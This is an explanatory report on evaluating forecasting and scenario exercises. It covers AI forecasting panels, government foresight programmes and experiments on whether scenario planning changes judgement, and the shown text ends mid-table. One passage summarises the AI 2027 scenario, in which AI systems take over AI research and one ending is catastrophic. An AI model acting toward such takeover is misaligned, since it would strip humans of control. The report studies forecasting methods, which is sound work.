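# Evaluating whether AI forecasting and scenario exercises achieve their stated purposes

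## What forecasting and scenario exercises are for

Forecasting and scenario exercises are organised attempts to work out what may happen. Governments, companies, charities and research groups run them on subjects such as pandemics, energy and war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a common subject because well-informed people disagree widely about how fast it will advance and how it will affect work, science and security. Some exercises produce a table of probabilities, some produce a story, and others produce little more than a discussion among the participants.

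Organisers also want different things from these exercises. Some want to be right about 2030, while others want officials to think about a crisis before it happens, and may not mind much if that particular crisis never happens. An exercise can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other, so an evaluator has to begin with its *stated purpose*, meaning what the organisers or funders said beforehand it was meant to achieve.

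### The main kinds of exercise

A *forecasting programme* collects probabilities or numerical estimates on stated questions, often with the forecasters' written reasons, and usually scores the forecasts later. It might ask forecasters what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030, with rules set in advance for deciding the answer.

This report returns often to three AI programmes of this kind. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run since June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, who answer a survey every month. Members of the public also answer, as do superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.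 The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat questions so that it can track how the same people's views change. In 2026 it asked the panel a question from the first survey again, for its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute. Participants forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with some forecasts covering the next few years and others the end of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

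The annual AI forecasting survey is a lighter exercise, an online form from the explainer site AI Digest and its parent organisation, Sage. A writer at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence filled in the first edition in December 2024. That edition had eleven questions about the end of 2025: five on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), four on the risk categories OpenAI uses to grade its own models, one on revenue and one on how much the public would care about AI. AI Digest worked on the next edition with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, which announced it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

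A *scenario exercise* consists of writing or discussing one or more detailed accounts of how the future could go. Organisers who write several scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, say) usually make no claim about which one will happen. They want readers to try a plan against each. A single detailed scenario follows one path closely instead. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), an online story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass humans at everything. The story then splits into two endings, one catastrophic and one more hopeful. The team, most of them at the AI Futures Project, wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process.

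The more details a scenario includes, the less likely it is to get them all right. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, Eli Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that many specifics were individually unlikely. Even a story with twenty independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of getting all twenty right. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the story too calm as a whole. Lifland's example was a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It never looks likely enough to include, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

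In a *tabletop game*, participants play governments, companies or other actors and respond to events. The AI Futures Project's game takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than humans and China has stolen a copy. After that, every run goes differently. The project's *About Us* reports more than 30 runs, with players including researchers at AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. A game may produce notes, but most of its results are in the players' memories and thinking.

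Governments often combine such methods in a *foresight programme*, an organised and usually public effort to explore long-term futures and use the results to inform policy.

### Six purposes and their tests

Organisers of these exercises state six main purposes. Each needs its own evidence.

| Stated purpose | Observation that would show success | Observation that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
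| Accuracy | Once the answers are known, the forecasts prove closer than a simple rule such as "the trend continues" | The simple rule does as well or better |
| Preparation for several futures | Plans hold up under each scenario, and when events turn, the organisation responds better than similar ones that did no such work | Plans still depend on one future, and the organisation improvises like everyone else |
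| Changed thinking among participants | Participants' judgements shift in the intended direction, and by more than those of comparable people who stayed away | Judgements stay put, or shift just as much among people who stayed away |
| A better decision | Decision makers choose differently because of the exercise, and the new choice serves their aims better | They choose what they would have chosen anyway, or something worse |
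| Public debate | Outsiders publish objections, rival forecasts or alternative scenarios that they would not otherwise have written | Few people respond, or they respond only to the headline |
| Finding out whose forecasts to trust | The people who forecast best on early questions also forecast best on later ones | Early scores give no guide to later ones |

Accuracy has the most settled test, although the details of scoring matter. The test works only on forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. Futuribles' *Can a Foresight Exercise be Evaluated?*, a short guide from a French foresight organisation, lists refutability among the things that give a conjecture value. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in *AI 2027*, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and they chose concrete predictions so that people could judge years later who had been right. It is less clear whether to score them on the scenario's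 dates or on their probabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, that it depicts roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If superhuman AI arrived in 2029, the scenario would have the wrong year, but their probabilities might still score reasonably well.

Murphy and colleagues want LEAP to give a clear summary of what experts believe. A panel could do this perfectly even if the experts were wrong about nearly everything, though readers can easily confuse this aim with accuracy. Evaluating the summary means checking whether the panel is a representative sample of the wider body of experts, which requires no knowledge of the future.

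Scenarios do not need to be accurate to help people prepare, either. A ministry that rehearses three scenarios may find and fix a flaw in its plans, and the fix may also help in a fourth that nobody described. Preparation is hard to evaluate because a full test requires a crisis. Until one comes, an evaluator can only check on paper whether the plans would work in each scenario.

The XPT's organisers could measure whether the exercise changed participants' thinking. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts, and comparing forecasts from before and after the arguments would show any change. Evidence about the tabletop game is much thinner. The AI Futures Project reports that the game helped its own thinking and that many participants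 found the same, but players who enjoyed the game might say so without having changed their beliefs. A change in thinking is also not always an improvement, since a participant may leave more confident and less accurate.

Improving decisions is the purpose funders and governments care about most often, and the hardest to demonstrate. Murphy and colleagues clearly had decisions in mind, because they chose the kinds of experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), a report on a conference session, makes the general case that estimating how likely outcomes are, and revising those estimates as news arrives, can help anyone who must act under uncertainty. But a forecast can help only if some possible answer would lead the decision maker to choose differently, so it can't help a minister who would sign the same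 bill whether the probability was 5% or 60%.

The test for public debate is looser, because engagement is harder to count than attention. Taylor Gordon Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, as hoping that readers would object to it and "write their own thing". Lunt published his own predictions because he thought the scenario's were far off, which is one clear instance of the intended effect. The AI Futures Project also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Counting those payments would be a crude measure of debate, but better than counting page views, since each payment requires somebody to have engaged with the claims.

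The last purpose in the table arises because policymakers cannot wait until 2040 to learn who was right about 2040. Murphy and colleagues propose asking the same people short-run and long-run questions, finding out who does well on the short-run ones, and looking at what those people expect later on. The XPT had the same aim three years earlier. This approach works only if skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to events decades away. If short-run accuracy had no connection with long-run views, a researcher might still judge the exercise a success because it answered that question, but a minister might not, because it would not show whom to believe.

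### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators distinguish three possible results of an exercise. An *output* is what the exercise produces directly, such as a report. An *outcome* is a change in what people know, think or do. An *impact* is a longer-term change in the world that follows from the outcome.

Imagine that a health ministry brings 20 officials to a two-day workshop on AI. They write three scenarios with ten dated predictions for the next three years. Eighteen of the officials rate the workshop as excellent. Three years later, only two of the ten predictions have come true, while someone who assumed that recent trends would continue would have got six right. However, the ministry did change one policy soon after the workshop, requiring hospitals that use AI to read scans to keep enough staff to read them if the system fails.

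The scenarios and predictions are outputs. The rule and the officials' new worry about failures are outcomes. The impact, if there is one, is that patients still get their results on the day the system goes down.

An exercise's *theory of change* is the series of steps that is supposed to lead from its output to its purpose. Here, the scenarios are supposed to worry officials, the officials to make a rule, the rule to get hospitals to hire staff, and the staff to help patients. Any step can fail. Hospitals might accept the rule but never hire anyone, and an evaluator who looked only at the ministry's rulebook would miss it. In *How can futures work and foresight be evaluated?*, written for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Pinja Parkkonen recommends studying how outcomes come about as well as what they are, and looking at individuals and organisations separately. The separation matters here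 because twenty officials may learn a great deal and then move to other jobs, leaving the ministry as it was.

How much credit the workshop deserves depends on its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the ministry's auditors were already pressing for the same rule and would have won it a year later. The workshop then brought one extra year of protection, which is worth a lot if a system fails during that year and very little otherwise. Or suppose the rule had an 80% chance of passing anyway. The workshop then raised the chance by at most 20 percentage points, and an organiser who claims credit for the whole rule overstates the effect at least fivefold.

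Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the workshop, so they have to estimate it, for example from similar ministries that held no workshop or from drafts written before it. In *How are we Doing?*, an article for the Association of Professional Futurists, Annette Gardner lists proving causation and the long delay before effects appear among the main obstacles to evaluating foresight. A 2021 survey of the association's members found that many did not evaluate their work or did not know how.

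Whether the imagined workshop succeeded depends on its purpose. Its predictions were badly inaccurate, but it probably led to a better decision, provided that the rule would not have been introduced anyway and is worth the cost of the extra staff. It worked fairly well as preparation, because staff who can read scans are useful in many futures, including ones the officials never imagined. Nobody recorded what the participants believed beforehand, so we cannot tell whether it changed their thinking. It started no public debate if the ministry kept the scenarios private. Because the group made its ten predictions jointly, they cannot be used to judge which official to trust next time. The eighteen excellent ratings are not evidence that the workshop achieved any of these six purposes, although ratings are the easiest evidence for an organiser to collect.

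Organisers therefore have to choose the purpose first, because nearly any exercise will pass if they can choose it afterwards. Suppose a worthless workshop has a one-in-five chance of looking good on each of the six tests, and the tests are independent. It then has a 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, chance of looking good on at least one. Futuribles asks for clear objectives and assessment criteria, and for results that nobody has settled in advance.

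Published statements of purpose often don't specify a change in beliefs or decisions by which to judge an exercise. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create a panel of experts who will forecast developments in AI. The panel is an output, and the short notice doesn't say whose beliefs or decisions it should change. *AI 2027* has the opposite problem of many purposes. It was meant to be accurate and to prompt a broad public conversation, and Lifland told AXRP that it was also meant to fill a gap in the literature, help like-minded people set priorities, and reach a wide audience. Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that they were presenting a recommendation as a prediction in order to make it come true, but readers were still arguing over that denial in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

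## How government foresight programmes have been evaluated

Governments ran large foresight programmes long before there were panels on AI. Britain started its national programme in 1993, and several other European countries ran their own over the following decade, mostly to decide which fields of science and technology should get public funding. Some governments later had outside experts evaluate what the programmes had achieved, and these evaluations show which effects are easy to establish and which are not.

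### Three criteria and their successors

Evaluators of foresight often use three criteria that the science-policy researchers Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan proposed in 2004. Haegeman, Spiesberger and Könnölä (2017) list them first among twelve evaluation frameworks in *Evaluating foresight in transnational research programming*. *Efficiency of implementation* is how well the organisers ran the exercise with the time and money they had. *Impact and effectiveness* covers whether the exercise met its objectives and what resulted from it. *Appropriateness* is whether it made sense to run the exercise at all.

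An exercise can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The imaginary health ministry's workshop was cheap and led to a new rule about hospital staffing. But suppose the ministry already knew that scan-reading systems fail, and its problem was that it couldn't pay enough people to read scans by hand. Then the workshop was inappropriate, however well the organisers ran it, because the ministry needed a bigger budget.

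Many evaluators add a fourth criterion with an ugly name, *behavioural additionality*. It means the programme's counterfactual effect on how people and organisations behave.

Later researchers mostly tried to define impact more precisely. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) classifies effects by what they do for policy and how soon they appear. A programme can inform policymakers, advise them by turning general findings into options for a particular ministry, or make a policy easier to carry out, for example by bringing together the people who will have to cooperate on it. Each kind of effect can be immediate, intermediate or ultimate. For example, a first meeting between a scientist and an official is an immediate effect, a joint project between them is an intermediate one, and a lasting change in what a research council funds is an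 ultimate one. Classifying effects by timing helps evaluators avoid judging a programme a failure in its first year because no law has changed.

In *Developing the capacity to assess the impact of foresight*, Johnston (2012) drew on his experience of more than 100 projects to identify four categories of impact: raising awareness, informing policy, improving the capacity to deal with uncertainty, and influencing policy, investment or public attitudes. Separating informing from influencing is useful because a minister may read a foresight report and quote it in a speech without changing her plans.

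Another approach is to compare a programme's impact with what its organisers expected. Li, Kang and Lee, in *Developing the evaluation framework of technology foresight program*, treat the gap between the two as the measure of effectiveness, with indicators such as the number of networks formed or the influence on science funding. If the organisers write their expectations down beforehand, they can't pick a flattering measure later. However, the method favours programmes with low expectations. A programme that hoped to influence ten policies and influenced six would score worse than one that expected to influence a single policy and did. Evaluators who use this method should therefore report the size of the effect as well as the gap.

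All these frameworks help an evaluator decide where to look, but they are much less useful for determining whether the programme caused what the evaluator finds.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Haegeman and colleagues published an unusually full evaluation of a foresight project that research funders in the ERA.Net RUS network ran from 2010 to 2014. The funders came from the EU, its associated countries and Russia, and the project cost about €400,000. Participants discussed four scenarios for scientific cooperation up to 2020, ranging from a "policy paradise" to a breakdown. They also answered a survey twice, seeing the first round's results before the second, and attended workshops to choose research topics that both sides would fund.

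An evaluator starts by recovering the objectives, usually from the grant agreement and early plans. Sometimes this search shows that the exercise can't be evaluated. *Criteria to Assess High-Quality Food Systems Foresight in Africa* (2026), a guide from the Forum for Agricultural Research in Africa, includes a useful preliminary check. The evaluator asks whether the exercise had a clear purpose and a plausible route to it, whether records exist, and whether anyone will use the findings. The Russian project's purpose was only partly clear. It was supposed to produce a vision paper and an action plan, which are easy to check for, but nobody can test its aim of supporting "sustainable" cooperation until someone specifies how much cooperation and for how long.

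The next step is to choose indicators. The network had already held a funding competition in 2011 on topics the funders had agreed by email. It held another in 2014 on topics from the foresight workshops, so the evaluators could compare the two.

| Science and technology competition | Topics agreed by email | Topics from the foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Funding organisations | 18 | 21 |
| Countries | 11 | 14 |
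| Budget | €7 million | €13.5 million |
| Projects funded | 31 | 45 |
| Share of proposals funded | 17% | 24% |

The larger budget is more than enough to explain the apparent improvement in the last row. Haegeman and colleagues give the foresight part of the credit, though they grant that the rate depends on the money available. The number of proposals hardly changed, at about 180, while the budget nearly doubled to €13.5 million. At the first competition's average grant, that would have paid for about 60 projects, but the funders supported 45. It would be more useful to ask whether the foresight brought in the extra money.

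The evaluators held ten interviews with officials, funders and advisers who had taken part in the project but had not managed it. Some interviews took place about ten months after the project ended and the rest the following spring. The evaluators asked which outputs the interviewees could identify, how people had used them, and whether policymakers at home had discussed them. They also surveyed funders and both successful and unsuccessful applicants. Of the 288 people they invited, 122 replied.

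The evaluator then has to judge attribution, meaning how much of a change to credit to the exercise. The best evidence here concerns the Russian science ministry, which joined the second competition partly because the funders had chosen the topics openly. The earlier exchange of emails had not allowed this. An interviewer can check the reason for a specific decision like this one. Other claims are weaker. For example, the evaluators list the renewal of the EU–Russia science agreement in early 2014 among the measures from the vision paper that had since come about, but the renewal is an effect of the foresight only if the agreement would otherwise have lapsed or changed.

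The evaluators also matched names and found that the leaders of 65 of the 1,090 teams that applied had answered the foresight survey. They took this as a sign that the survey had informed and mobilised researchers. But the survey had gone mostly to researchers already working across the EU–Russia border, who were the most likely to apply for such money anyway. Judging the survey's effect would require knowing how many similar researchers applied without having seen it.

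Haegeman and colleagues reported the effects separately for researchers, funders and policymakers, and listed what the project had failed to do, such as involving regional governments systematically. Others could copy both practices. They also suggest that each group could weight the criteria for itself. The choice of weights can change whether an exercise is judged a success. Suppose an exercise scores 2 out of 10 for its effect on policy and 9 for the relationships it built. A funder who puts 70% of the weight on policy gives it 4.1 overall, and a participant who puts 70% on relationships gives it 6.9.

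The evaluation's main weakness is that all three evaluators had helped to design or carry out the project, as they acknowledge. People who ran an exercise know where to look for its effects but have less reason to look for other explanations for them.

### What evaluators found in four countries

Sweden's second national technology foresight programme, which ran from 2002 to 2004, is a clear example of a programme that pleased its participants but had little apparent effect on policy. Li and colleagues note that its organisers had strong government support but did not run it on the government's behalf. An international team evaluated it in 2005. Havas and colleagues, who reviewed this evaluation and three others, report that nearly all participants enjoyed taking part and thought it a great learning experience. Some expected it to help their careers. A satisfaction survey alone would have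 made the programme look very successful, but the team found little sign that it had influenced political decisions. The final report came out too late to affect the government's research bill, and some readers thought it party-political. Its recommendations were also too broad for any one ministry to act on, and civil servants already had many similar reports to read.

Hungary's foresight programme ran from 1997 to 2001. An international panel evaluated it in 2004, using a survey that drew 62 responses. Respondents thought it had mainly got people to think longer term and work across disciplines. They rated its effect on its original objectives as weak, especially its influence on the direction of research in industry and the public sector. The government had acted on few of the programme's many recommendations. However, the panel found traces of the programme in official documents on transport,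 health, the environment and information technology, some of which repeated its wording exactly.

The British programme evaluated in 2006 consisted of separate projects, so the evaluators could make some comparisons between them. Li and colleagues report that they interviewed 8 members of the foresight team and 28 stakeholders. The flooding project did best, according to Havas and colleagues. The environment ministry used it heavily in its long-term strategy, and the Treasury said it had contributed to the 2004 spending review, which kept funding for flood management high. A project on uses of the electromagnetic spectrum influenced what the research councils offered to fund, but fewer researchers responded than the councils had hoped. A project on cybercrime may have lost some influence when the responsible minister changed. The only evidence the evaluators found in industry was anecdotal,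 mostly from participants who thought the events had been successful and interesting.

These differences suggest that a project needs somebody in government who wants its results. The flooding project had a ministry with a strategy to write and a budget to defend, while the Swedish report had no such owner. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a ministry that badly wants a report may already have decided what to do.

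The organisers of Malta's pilot foresight project on information technology and education made it easier to evaluate by setting five measures of success. These included scenarios good enough to publish, the involvement of people from outside the usual circle, and new partnerships between government and business. Another measure was whether the foresight led to changes in the text of the National Development Plan, which anyone with the drafts can check. According to a later analysis, the project met its objectives and also had unplanned effects, such as panel members starting their own foresight projects in theatre and tourism.

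### The European Environment Agency's review

For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and three colleagues at RAND Europe looked for wider evidence on whether scenarios work. They started with titles suggested by practitioners and academics, then followed citations forwards and backwards until they had 52 books, articles and reports. They left out the much larger literature that only proposes a method or describes using one.

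The collection contains little compelling evidence for the benefits often claimed for scenarios. Only one study in it measured whether organisations that use scenarios perform better. That study covered two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that firms using scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. The result is encouraging, but the causation could run the other way, since profitable firms can afford more planners. Several other studies reported that individual participants had learned something or changed their views.

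There was less evidence on policy. Practitioners and policymakers who reviewed the effects of foresight in a series of workshops concluded that it had limited relevance to practical decisions. A comparison of four exercises on global change found that people mostly used climate scenarios as inputs to more modelling, although the scenarios sometimes helped to frame public debate. The reviewers attributed this limited influence partly to the way governments work. A company's planners usually know who their client is, but an environmental scenario may concern five ministries with different aims, each busy with this year's problems.

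Advocates say that scenarios prepare organisations by helping them find robust strategies, meaning plans that do reasonably well across many different futures. The most important gap in the evidence was that the reviewers found no study that had thoroughly tested this claim by checking later how organisations that used scenarios had fared. The negative findings are more believable because the European Environment Agency was studying how to make better use of scenarios, and so had good reason to want them to succeed.

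The field has done more evaluation since then, but in 2026 FARA still criticised practitioners for claiming a lot for foresight while documenting too few of its results.

### Delay and shared credit

Timing also makes foresight programmes hard to evaluate. Officials need time to absorb new ideas, and policies then go through months or years of bargaining. Yet Havas and colleagues show that the Swedish and Maltese evaluations came one year after the programmes ended and the Hungarian one after three, while the British programme was evaluated before it had ended. Hungary's government approved its first strategy for science, technology and innovation in 2007, with explicit references to the foresight programme's visions of the future, which was too late for the 2004 evaluation panel to count. But waiting longer makes effects harder to trace to a programme, because people forget, change jobs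 and come under many other influences.

It is also hard to separate the effects of a foresight programme from those of the people in it, because the experts who lead one often also advise ministries outside it. If a recommendation becomes policy, the cause may be the foresight report or a conversation that would have taken place anyway. Havas and colleagues quote an official judgement that some or all of the successes of British foresight might have happened without it, partly or later. They reply that a vision many people have worked out together is more likely to be carried out than the same idea held by one person. This claimed benefit of joint work is plausible, but it needs its own evidence. An evaluator could look for ideas that the same experts had pressed on the ministry before the programme, and check whether the ministry adopted them faster afterwards.

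FARA goes further and holds that foresight evaluators have no counterfactual, because nobody can compare several possible futures. Hungary does have only one future, but the evaluator wants to know what a ministry would have done without the exercise, and there are many ministries, regions and agencies to compare. A programme with more good proposals than it can fund could choose among them by lottery and track the departments that lost as a comparison group. With a dozen departments the result would be noisy, so the evaluator would still need to trace particular decisions, but this would be better evidence than asking the organisers.

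Tracing documents also has a limit. A sentence copied from a foresight report into a strategy shows that somebody used the report, but not that the report changed a decision. An official short of time may have copied it to support a decision already made. Comparing drafts from before and after the report appeared gives stronger evidence of influence, particularly if the later draft commits money to something the earlier one left out.

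### Networks and shared understanding as aims

Many practitioners think that evaluations like these focus on the wrong thing, because the reports matter less than the people who met while writing them. Havas and colleagues note that participants in many programmes have said the same, and that a shared picture of the future can partly come true because it leads companies, researchers and officials to make decisions that fit together. On this view, the Hungarian programme did rather well.

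The reply is fair if the organisers stated these aims in advance. A government that funds a programme to bring isolated researchers together should judge it on whether it did so. The government still has to measure this, and Havas and colleagues concede that researchers know little about whether participants stay in touch after a project ends. The British experience suggests that networks last mainly when someone keeps funding them.

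Li and colleagues propose counting the networks formed, which is a start, but the count would include inactive networks, such as a mailing list that nobody reads. FARA recommends social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom and how this changes. The evaluator can ask participants whom they have worked with or consulted in the past six months, once before the exercise, once at the end and again two years later. Suppose 40 people take part, which makes 780 possible pairs, and 60 pairs are in working contact beforehand, 200 at the end and 90 two years later. An evaluator who stopped measuring at the end would report 140 new relationships, but the increase after two years was only 30. If the number of pairs in contact rose from 60 to 75 over the same period in a similar group that was not brought together, only about 15 of those 30 can be attributed to the exercise.

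Shared understanding needs a different measure, because people can agree on words and mean different things by them. The European Environment Agency describes a Dutch spatial-planning institute whose team built scenarios on the usual grid, with two major uncertainties as its axes. Researchers who observed the project found three contradictory interpretations of the axes. The team never resolved them and went on to produce several publications that treated the axes differently. An evaluator could detect this problem by asking participants, separately and in writing, what the main terms mean and which problems are most urgent, both before and after the exercise. If the exercise has built shared understanding, their answers should converge more than those of similar people who did not take part, though the group may still have agreed on something false.

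FARA suggests outcome harvesting for effects that nobody could have foreseen. The evaluator collects changes in what people do and works backwards to see whether the exercise contributed. This would suit Malta's unexpected theatre and tourism projects, but the method tends to gather successes. The evaluator therefore has to ask what else could explain each change, preferably by consulting somebody with no stake in the answer.

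### A current standard

FARA produced its guide with the University of Oxford and Foresight4Food, an initiative that promotes foresight about food and farming. It contains nine criteria for good foresight work, which practitioners and evaluation experts helped to develop in workshops in Oxford, Addis Ababa, Kigali and Nairobi:

- the preconditions for foresight to bring about major change
- relevance to the local context and society
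- inclusion and empowerment
- transparency, accountability and ethics
- sound theory and methods
- adequate planning and resources
- strategic communication
- a place within institutions
- a shift in how people think and behave

Most of the nine criteria concern how organisers should design, run and present the work. Only the last is plainly an effect, although a lasting place within institutions could also be one. The Swedish evaluation shows why some of the others matter, since a report that comes out late and looks partisan has little chance of influencing decisions. But they are conditions for success, and a programme could meet seven or eight of them without changing any decisions.

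FARA also tells evaluators never to focus on predictive accuracy, on the grounds that the future is unknowable. This makes sense for scenarios that were not offered as predictions, but it would be a bad rule for a forecasting programme or for a scenario like *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate.

One of the guide's own cases shows how much the criteria leave open. In Nakuru County, Kenya, some 40 people from government, business and civil society spent two years developing a vision for the county's food system. The county government committed itself to the resulting manifesto and set up a working group. Parents' associations then unexpectedly used the foresight tools to design school meal programmes and lobby for money from local budgets. Foresight4Food helped run the process and write the guide, so this is again an account by people who were involved. An outside evaluator could start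 by checking the local budgets to see whether the parents got the money.

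## Whether scenario work changes participants' judgement

Evaluators of government foresight programmes mostly learned about participants' thinking by asking them afterwards. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can record what people think before and after scenario work and compare them with people who did something else. Scenario planners claim that the work makes people less overconfident, gets them to consider a wider range of futures, and leads them to choose more flexible plans. All three claims suit this kind of test.

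Few researchers have tested whether scenario work changes participants' judgement. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) reviewed 137 articles and judged the evidence insufficient, partly because much of it comes from practitioners describing their own workshops. For her doctoral thesis, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) searched for studies of whether scenario work affects biased thinking. She found 748 distinct documents but kept only 16, two of them mainly qualitative.

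The studies were also small. The median condition in Crawford's review had 34 participants in studies of students and 28 in studies of professionals. With 30 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the exercise lifts the average participant above about three-quarters of the comparison group. Few one-day workshops are likely to do that, so a null result from a study this size is only weak evidence that a workshop had no effect.

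### Overconfidence

People are overconfident if they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. Researchers often measure this with confidence ranges. A manager might say she is 90% sure that her company's market share next year will be between 18% and 22%. If she makes a hundred such statements and the true figure falls inside her range only sixty times, her ranges are too narrow.

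Schoemaker (1993) describes two experiments in *Multiple scenario development* in which MBA students forecast ranges for strategic issues of their own choosing, such as profit margins. The students built scenarios from a single page of instructions, without a facilitator. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the students gave wider ranges after using the scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges simply because he asked them the same question twice.

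In a 1996 study, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends over five decades, including world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who used none.

The control group makes the later result more credible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The MBA students probably knew more about their topics, and giving a wide range is different from feeling doubtful. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, note that Kuhn and Sniezek thought conflicting information made participants more uncertain, even though the participants' confidence didn't fall.

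Phadnis and colleagues studied this question with practitioners, in workshops they ran for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. They judged real investments, such as highways and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon, and they knew that the host agency would use their evaluations.

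Each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days before the workshop and then read one scenario, which the researchers assigned at random within each type of organisation. Each expert spent the morning discussing that scenario with others who had read it, then answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon the experts saw all the scenarios and answered it a third time.

At the port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before they had seen any scenario and 81.4% after they had seen them all. Yet 198 of the 285 judgements had changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence in it. At the state transport department, 189 of 343 had changed. Overall confidence did not shift significantly at either organisation because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

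The workshops may have improved the experts' judgement even though the average didn't change, if the overconfident experts became less sure and the underconfident ones surer. Nobody can check this until the investments have been in use for decades. The individual changes could also be mostly noise. People seldom give the same answers twice, especially on a seven-point scale like the one at the port, and without a control group we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

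The direction of the changes is more informative. Of the port experts' judgements that changed during the morning, 47% became more favourable to the investment, compared with 63% for investments that the group had voted useful in its own scenario. The other 53% became less favourable, compared with 69% for investments that the group had voted wasteful. This suggests that working with a single scenario makes people favour whatever would do well in it, which is a good reason to show them more than one. However, the same experts supplied both the votes and the judgements, so an expert who had turned against a rail line for some unrelated reason would have voted it wasteful and also judged it less favourably.

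After one scenario, experts at the state transport department changed only 36% of the judgements they had made with the highest confidence, compared with almost 70% of the others. Part of the gap exists because somebody at the top of the scale can't become more confident. Still, this is a discouraging result for a method that is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

### A wider range of futures

Considering several scenarios may not improve people's judgement. *Mind Wide Open*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must occur. Afterwards they added up to more than 100%, because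 each outcome seemed more likely once the experts had imagined how it could happen.

Suppose an expert starts a scenario exercise with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% for three outcomes and finishes with 60%, 40% and 30%. The total is now 130%, so she should be willing to pay up to £1.30 for a set of three bets that is certain to pay exactly £1. A facilitator can fix the arithmetic by asking her to scale the numbers down to about 46%, 31% and 23%, but only a record of outcomes could show whether these are better than the numbers she started with.

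A range of forecasts can also widen because of how the scenarios are presented. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which participants forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts, even though it had no bearing on what would happen in the scenario they were assuming. An evaluator who measured only the distance between the highest and lowest forecasts would mistake this contrast effect for broader thinking.

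The facilitator's wording may matter as well. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) tested a version of the standard method that aims to prepare people for surprises. Participants put numbers on extreme outcomes under one of three wordings, one of which asked what was "probable" and another what was "plausible". Derbyshire reports that the adapted method worked. If so, two workshops using the same scenarios could produce different ranges because their facilitators phrased one question differently.

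Considering several futures should also make people depend less on how someone first describes a problem. People show *framing bias* when they choose differently because of how the same facts are presented. For example, a project with a 70% chance of success sounds better than one with a 30% chance of failure. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students, a large sample for this field. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did.

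The comparison with other tools is valuable because almost any careful planning exercise might beat doing nothing. The measure of decision quality is weaker because the students rated their own decisions, and those who have worked through a demanding method may well feel that they decided wisely even if they did not.

In her own experiments, Crawford gave volunteers descriptions of an organisation, such as a zoo or a confectionery company, that made its situation sound more or less threatening. The volunteers then carried out separate stages of the standard scenario method. Even very small changes in the information biased their thinking in several ways. This need not contradict Meissner and Wulf, because scenario planning could reduce framing bias compared with other tools and still leave people sensitive to how the facilitator introduces the problem.

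### More flexible choices

Phadnis and colleagues tested the claim about flexibility at the federal agency. They asked 27 experts to recommend a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. The least flexible strategy was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure. The experts gave 351 recommendations before seeing the scenarios and another 351 after seeing all of them.

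| Recommended strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
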